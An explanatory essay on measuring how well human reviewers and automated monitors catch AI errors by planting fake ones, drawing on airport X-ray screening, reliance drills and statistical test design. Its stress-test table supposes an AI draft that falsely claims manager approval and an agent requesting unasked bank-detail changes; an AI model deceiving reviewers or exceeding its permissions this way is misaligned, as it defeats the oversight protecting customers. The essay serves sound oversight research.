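A planted error must not take effect if the reviewer approves it. The payment system can keep a hidden list of planted drafts and refuse to pay them. The customer still needs a real decision, so the original draft goes back to the reviewer afterwards. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) describes a similar safeguard for doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. The email system sends nothing during a test, and doctors can suspend testing when a message is urgent. Hunter and colleagues consider live tests too dangerous in work such as nuclear command, and would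 test reviewers there only in a training environment.

For each planted error, the shop records whether the reviewer caught it, how long she took, how many drafts she had already checked and how many were waiting. It also has to check her objections to ordinary drafts, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect catch rate. It then tells her which errors were planted, preferably before she spends time reporting a fake one.

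### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long used this method. In threat image projection, software adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to earlier suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted the technique to make screeners more diligent and to record their responses. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to check the bag again without the fake image.

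In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fake threats also did better in the covert tests. The odds of finding the real item rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fake threats.

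But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fake ones. An airport can still use scores on planted images to compare screeners or follow changes over time, but a screener who finds 90% of fake threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

Some fake images are easy to recognise. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports visible artefacts in 24% of a sample of images rated by screeners. Screeners may also remember images they have seen before. Buser and colleagues found that the average score at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images.

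Planted images can also show when attention declines. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners' catch rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. An organisation that reviews AI decisions could likewise use planted errors to decide when its reviewers need a break.

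Planted errors may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for letters that appeared only occasionally. In one experiment with 32 students, adding displays with planted letters raised the share of displays that contained a target from 20% to 40%. The students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with the extra displays and 68.0% without them, and their false alarms did not rise significantly.

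In another experiment, the students looked for two letters. When the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. If the same is true of reviewing documents, planting late refunds would help the shop's reviewer notice late refunds but not payments to the wrong account.

### The reliance drill

In 2024, Hunter and colleagues proposed that organisations use planted errors to test people who work with AI, and called the test a reliance drill. An investigator makes an AI system's output worse to see whether a person follows its advice on a problem she would solve better alone. The investigator can edit the output by hand or tell a language model to give a convincing wrong answer. Hunter and colleagues compare the drill to phishing simulations, in which companies send their own staff fake scam emails.

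In the medical example, the system plants an inaccuracy in one email in a thousand. If a doctor tries to send that email, the system points out the mistake, and if many doctors miss the planted errors, the organisation considers a training course. Such a low rate would disturb doctors very little, but collecting 50 results would take 50,000 emails.

A failed drill also doesn't prove over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it. A doctor who misses a wrong dose in an AI draft might have written the same wrong dose herself. To tell whether she over-relied on the AI, an organisation has to know how well she does without it.

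Hunter and colleagues outlined, but did not run, a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. It would test whether such drills make people more careful, and whether they also make people reject good advice.

Later experiments have used parts of the method. The vendor in Anthropic's study planted dangerous commands in testers' coding sessions, and Pădurean and colleagues' software planted bugs in students' programs. Neither the testers nor the students were reviewers doing their usual jobs. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo Research has planted failures to test the automated approvers of Anthropic and OpenAI. They add that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what AI companies' monitors flag.

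### Indicators, load limits and the combined miss rate

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists conditions for effective review, including the reviewer's competence, time and vigilance, and gives a way to measure each condition. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors when the reviewer works without AI |
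| Time | Median review time compared with the time available, and length of the queue |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time, and how often the reviewer overrules the system compared with its measured error rate |

The two catch rates are most useful together. If a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors when she works alone and 40% in normal work, she has the skill, and the organisation should look at her workload or how the AI system affects her judgment. If she catches 40% in both, she probably needs training or better information.

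Ghanem also proposes a ratio for checking whether planted errors are a good guide to real ones:

ρ = (miss rate on the system's own errors) / (miss rate on planted errors).

Suppose reviewers miss 20% of planted errors, but a careful recheck shows that they miss 50% of the system's own errors. Then ρ is 2.5, and the 80% catch rate on planted errors greatly overstates how well reviewers catch the system's errors. Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that the checker shares the system's blind spots. With human reviewers, it could also mean that the planted errors were too easy to spot.

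Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum sustainable workload per reviewer for each level of risk. When the workload exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

Planted errors can help an organisation find a limit on cases per hour, since Reid and colleagues don't give a number. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors at 10 cases an hour and 55% at 14, an organisation that requires a 75% catch rate could set its limit at 10. The report also recommends comparing what reviewers catch at their normal load with what they catch when they have enough time.

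Pistillo and colleagues want to measure automated and human review together. They would plant flaws across all of an AI company's agent activity and measure the share that neither the monitors nor people identify. If human reviewers see very little of that activity, testing them alone would leave out most failures.

The definition needs tightening, though, because a monitor can flag a flaw without anyone acting on it. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws and its monitors flag 160. People review 40 of the flagged cases and stop 30 of them, and engineers happen to stop another 4 that the monitors missed. Only 36 flaws, or 18%, go unidentified, but 166, or 83%, go ahead. Pistillo and colleagues' other measure, the time from an agent's action to a flag, a review and a fix, would reveal part of this problem. All 166 would be counted as misses if a flaw counted as caught only when someone or something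 stopped it in time.

### How many planted errors a test needs

If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 90%, but they may have been lucky or unlucky. The Wilson interval gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a measured rate p from n planted errors, it is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result for 45 out of 50 is about 79% to 96%.

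| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% |
| 500 | 450 | 87–92% |

An organisation needs about four times as many planted errors to halve the width of the interval around its estimated catch rate. Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish an excellent team from a poor one, but not a 90% catch rate from an 85% one.

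Even if reviewers catch every planted error, their true miss rate remains somewhat uncertain. If they miss a share m of errors, the chance that they miss none of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on m of roughly 3/n. With no misses in 300 planted errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. At one planted error per 100 items and four minutes per item, a test of that size takes 30,000 reviews, or 2,000 hours.

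These calculations assume that the results are independent. Ten copies of the same late refund provide less information than ten different errors, because a reviewer who recognises one copy will probably recognise the rest. Fifty results from one reviewer are also weak evidence about her colleagues.

### A test that combines the four stresses

High volume, drift, deception and tool misuse may do more harm together than separately. A reviewer with plenty of time might check a false explanation against the customer's file, while a busy one might have to accept it. An organisation can check this by testing every combination. The table lists possible test conditions for the refund example.

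| Stress | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | 9 cases an hour | 14 cases an hour |
| Drift | Error in a kind of case that the system often gets wrong | Error in a kind of case that it used to get right |
| Deception | The draft gives only the decision and the amount | The draft falsely claims that a manager has agreed |
| Tool misuse | The system recommends a wrong refund | The system asks to pay it and to change the customer's bank details, which nobody requested |

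Testing the four stresses at two levels each, in every combination, gives 16 conditions. With 50 planted errors per condition, the organisation needs 800 errors. If one item in every 100 contains a planted error, reviewers must check 80,000 items. At four minutes per item, this takes about 5,300 hours, or 44 working days for 20 people who each review for six hours a day.

Reviewers would do most of this work anyway. The 800 planted items add only about 53 hours of reviewing, plus the time to write them. But if the organisation raises the volume on purpose, reviewers may also miss more real errors. It would be safer to use periods that are already busy, or to have someone else check the approvals afterwards.

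The result for a single condition would still be rough. If reviewers caught 25 of the 50 errors under all four stresses, the interval would run from 37% to 63%. The effect of each individual stress would be clearer, because half of the 800 errors come with it and half without. Comparing these two groups of 400 gives about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%. If two stresses reinforce each other, the extra effect would have to be about 20 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected.

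The organisation can vary deception from one case to the next, but it has to keep volume high for a whole shift, so it needs many shifts with high volume and many without. A reviewer who learns that she missed an unfamiliar error will expect similar ones later, so each later test of drift needs either a new kind of error or different reviewers.

None of the experiments described so far combines all four stresses. Jones and colleagues, for example, tested deceptive advice, but not in a busy queue or with an agent that used tools.

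### Smaller tests and higher planting rates

An organisation can save time by testing fewer conditions or by planting errors more often.

| Design | Planted errors | Reviews | Hours at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 conditions, one error per 100 items | 800 | 80,000 | 5,333 |
| 8 of the 16 conditions, one per 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 2,667 |
| No stress and all four stresses, one per 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 667 |
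| All 16 conditions, 5 per 100 | 800 | 16,000 | 1,067 |
| All 16 conditions, 10 per 100 | 800 | 8,000 | 533 |

In the eight-condition test, the organisation would use the condition with no stresses, the six with two stresses and the one with all four. It could still estimate the effect of each stress if three stresses together have no effect beyond that of their pairs. But it couldn't tell whether high volume makes drift worse or deception makes tool misuse worse, because both effects would change the results in exactly the same way.

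Keeping all 16 conditions and planting 25 errors in each also takes 400 errors and 40,000 reviews. This design estimates the effect of each stress just as precisely and distinguishes the effects of different combinations of stresses. Using eight conditions is therefore worthwhile only if each condition is expensive to set up.

Comparing review under no stress with review under all four stresses at once takes only 667 hours and shows whether reviewers can cope with the worst case. If they can't, the organisation won't know which stress to deal with first. With 50 planted errors in each condition, the test would also have a good chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate only if it fell by about 28 percentage points or more, from 60% to 32%.

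Planting errors more often saves the most time, but it can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. If 1% of ordinary drafts are wrong and the shop plants 10 errors per 100 items, nearly 11% of the items the reviewer sees are wrong. Since people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common, her catch rate may be much higher than without the test. The experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets help mainly because they make targets seem more common.

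The higher catch rate is a distortion only if the organisation later stops planting errors. If it keeps planting them at the same rate, as airports do, the higher catch rate is part of how its review normally works, but reviewers spend a tenth of their time on fake cases. To find out how much the planting rate matters, an organisation can compare two rates, such as 1 and 5 per 100 cases, before it runs the larger test.

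### Alertness, realism and trust

Reviewers who know that errors may be planted will probably pay more attention, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests probably overstate how well people do in real work. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If reviewers who expect tests still miss half of the planted errors, and these are no harder to spot than real ones, they are unlikely to catch more than half of the errors in untested work.

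Immediate feedback could also lead reviewers to dismiss real errors. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as fake images may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that no fake is present. In the refund example, the reviewer might object to a real error, learn that nobody planted it and approve the draft after all. The feedback should include a reminder that a draft with no planted error can still be wrong.

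Planted errors will never include every kind of real error, and reviewers may learn to recognise the ones they see often. Ghanem recommends keeping the set of errors confidential and changing it regularly, partly because an attacker who knew the set could avoid its patterns. The organisation can add newly discovered mistakes to the set and recalculate ρ, but each recalculation requires a careful recheck of real approvals.

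Tests can also damage trust between staff and managers. Hunter and colleagues mention that people may become anxious if they think they could be tricked at any moment, or may switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. Some may overreact and reject good advice. Hunter and colleagues recommend a discussion after each drill but have no data on how common these reactions are. An organisation could check for overreaction by comparing false alarm rates before and after testing starts.

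### When a low score reflects the workload

The most serious objection to planting errors is that managers may punish reviewers for missing errors they had no time to find. In the European Union, airport screeners who score below a threshold on fake images must take extra training, and according to Buser and colleagues, some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores.

An individual's score needs far more data than a team's. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Buser and colleagues write that it should be at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

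r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁].

On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 fake images per screener, 0.8 required 214, and 0.9 required 481. In the last half-year, when most screeners had high scores and differed less from one another, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

A reviewer who checks 90 cases a day, with one planted error per 100 cases, would need about 238 working days to see 214 of these errors. The figure of 214 could be quite different for AI review because it depends on how much reviewers differ. Still, few organisations could fairly rank individual reviewers after a month of testing, although they could pool the results to measure the team.

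Even a precise individual score doesn't show why a reviewer missed an error. If she has time for only 25 full checks a day but her manager expects 90 reviews, a warning or a training course won't give her more time. The organisation should first test its reviewers at a load that allows full checks. If their catch rate recovers, it should reduce the load or hire more people before it penalises anyone.
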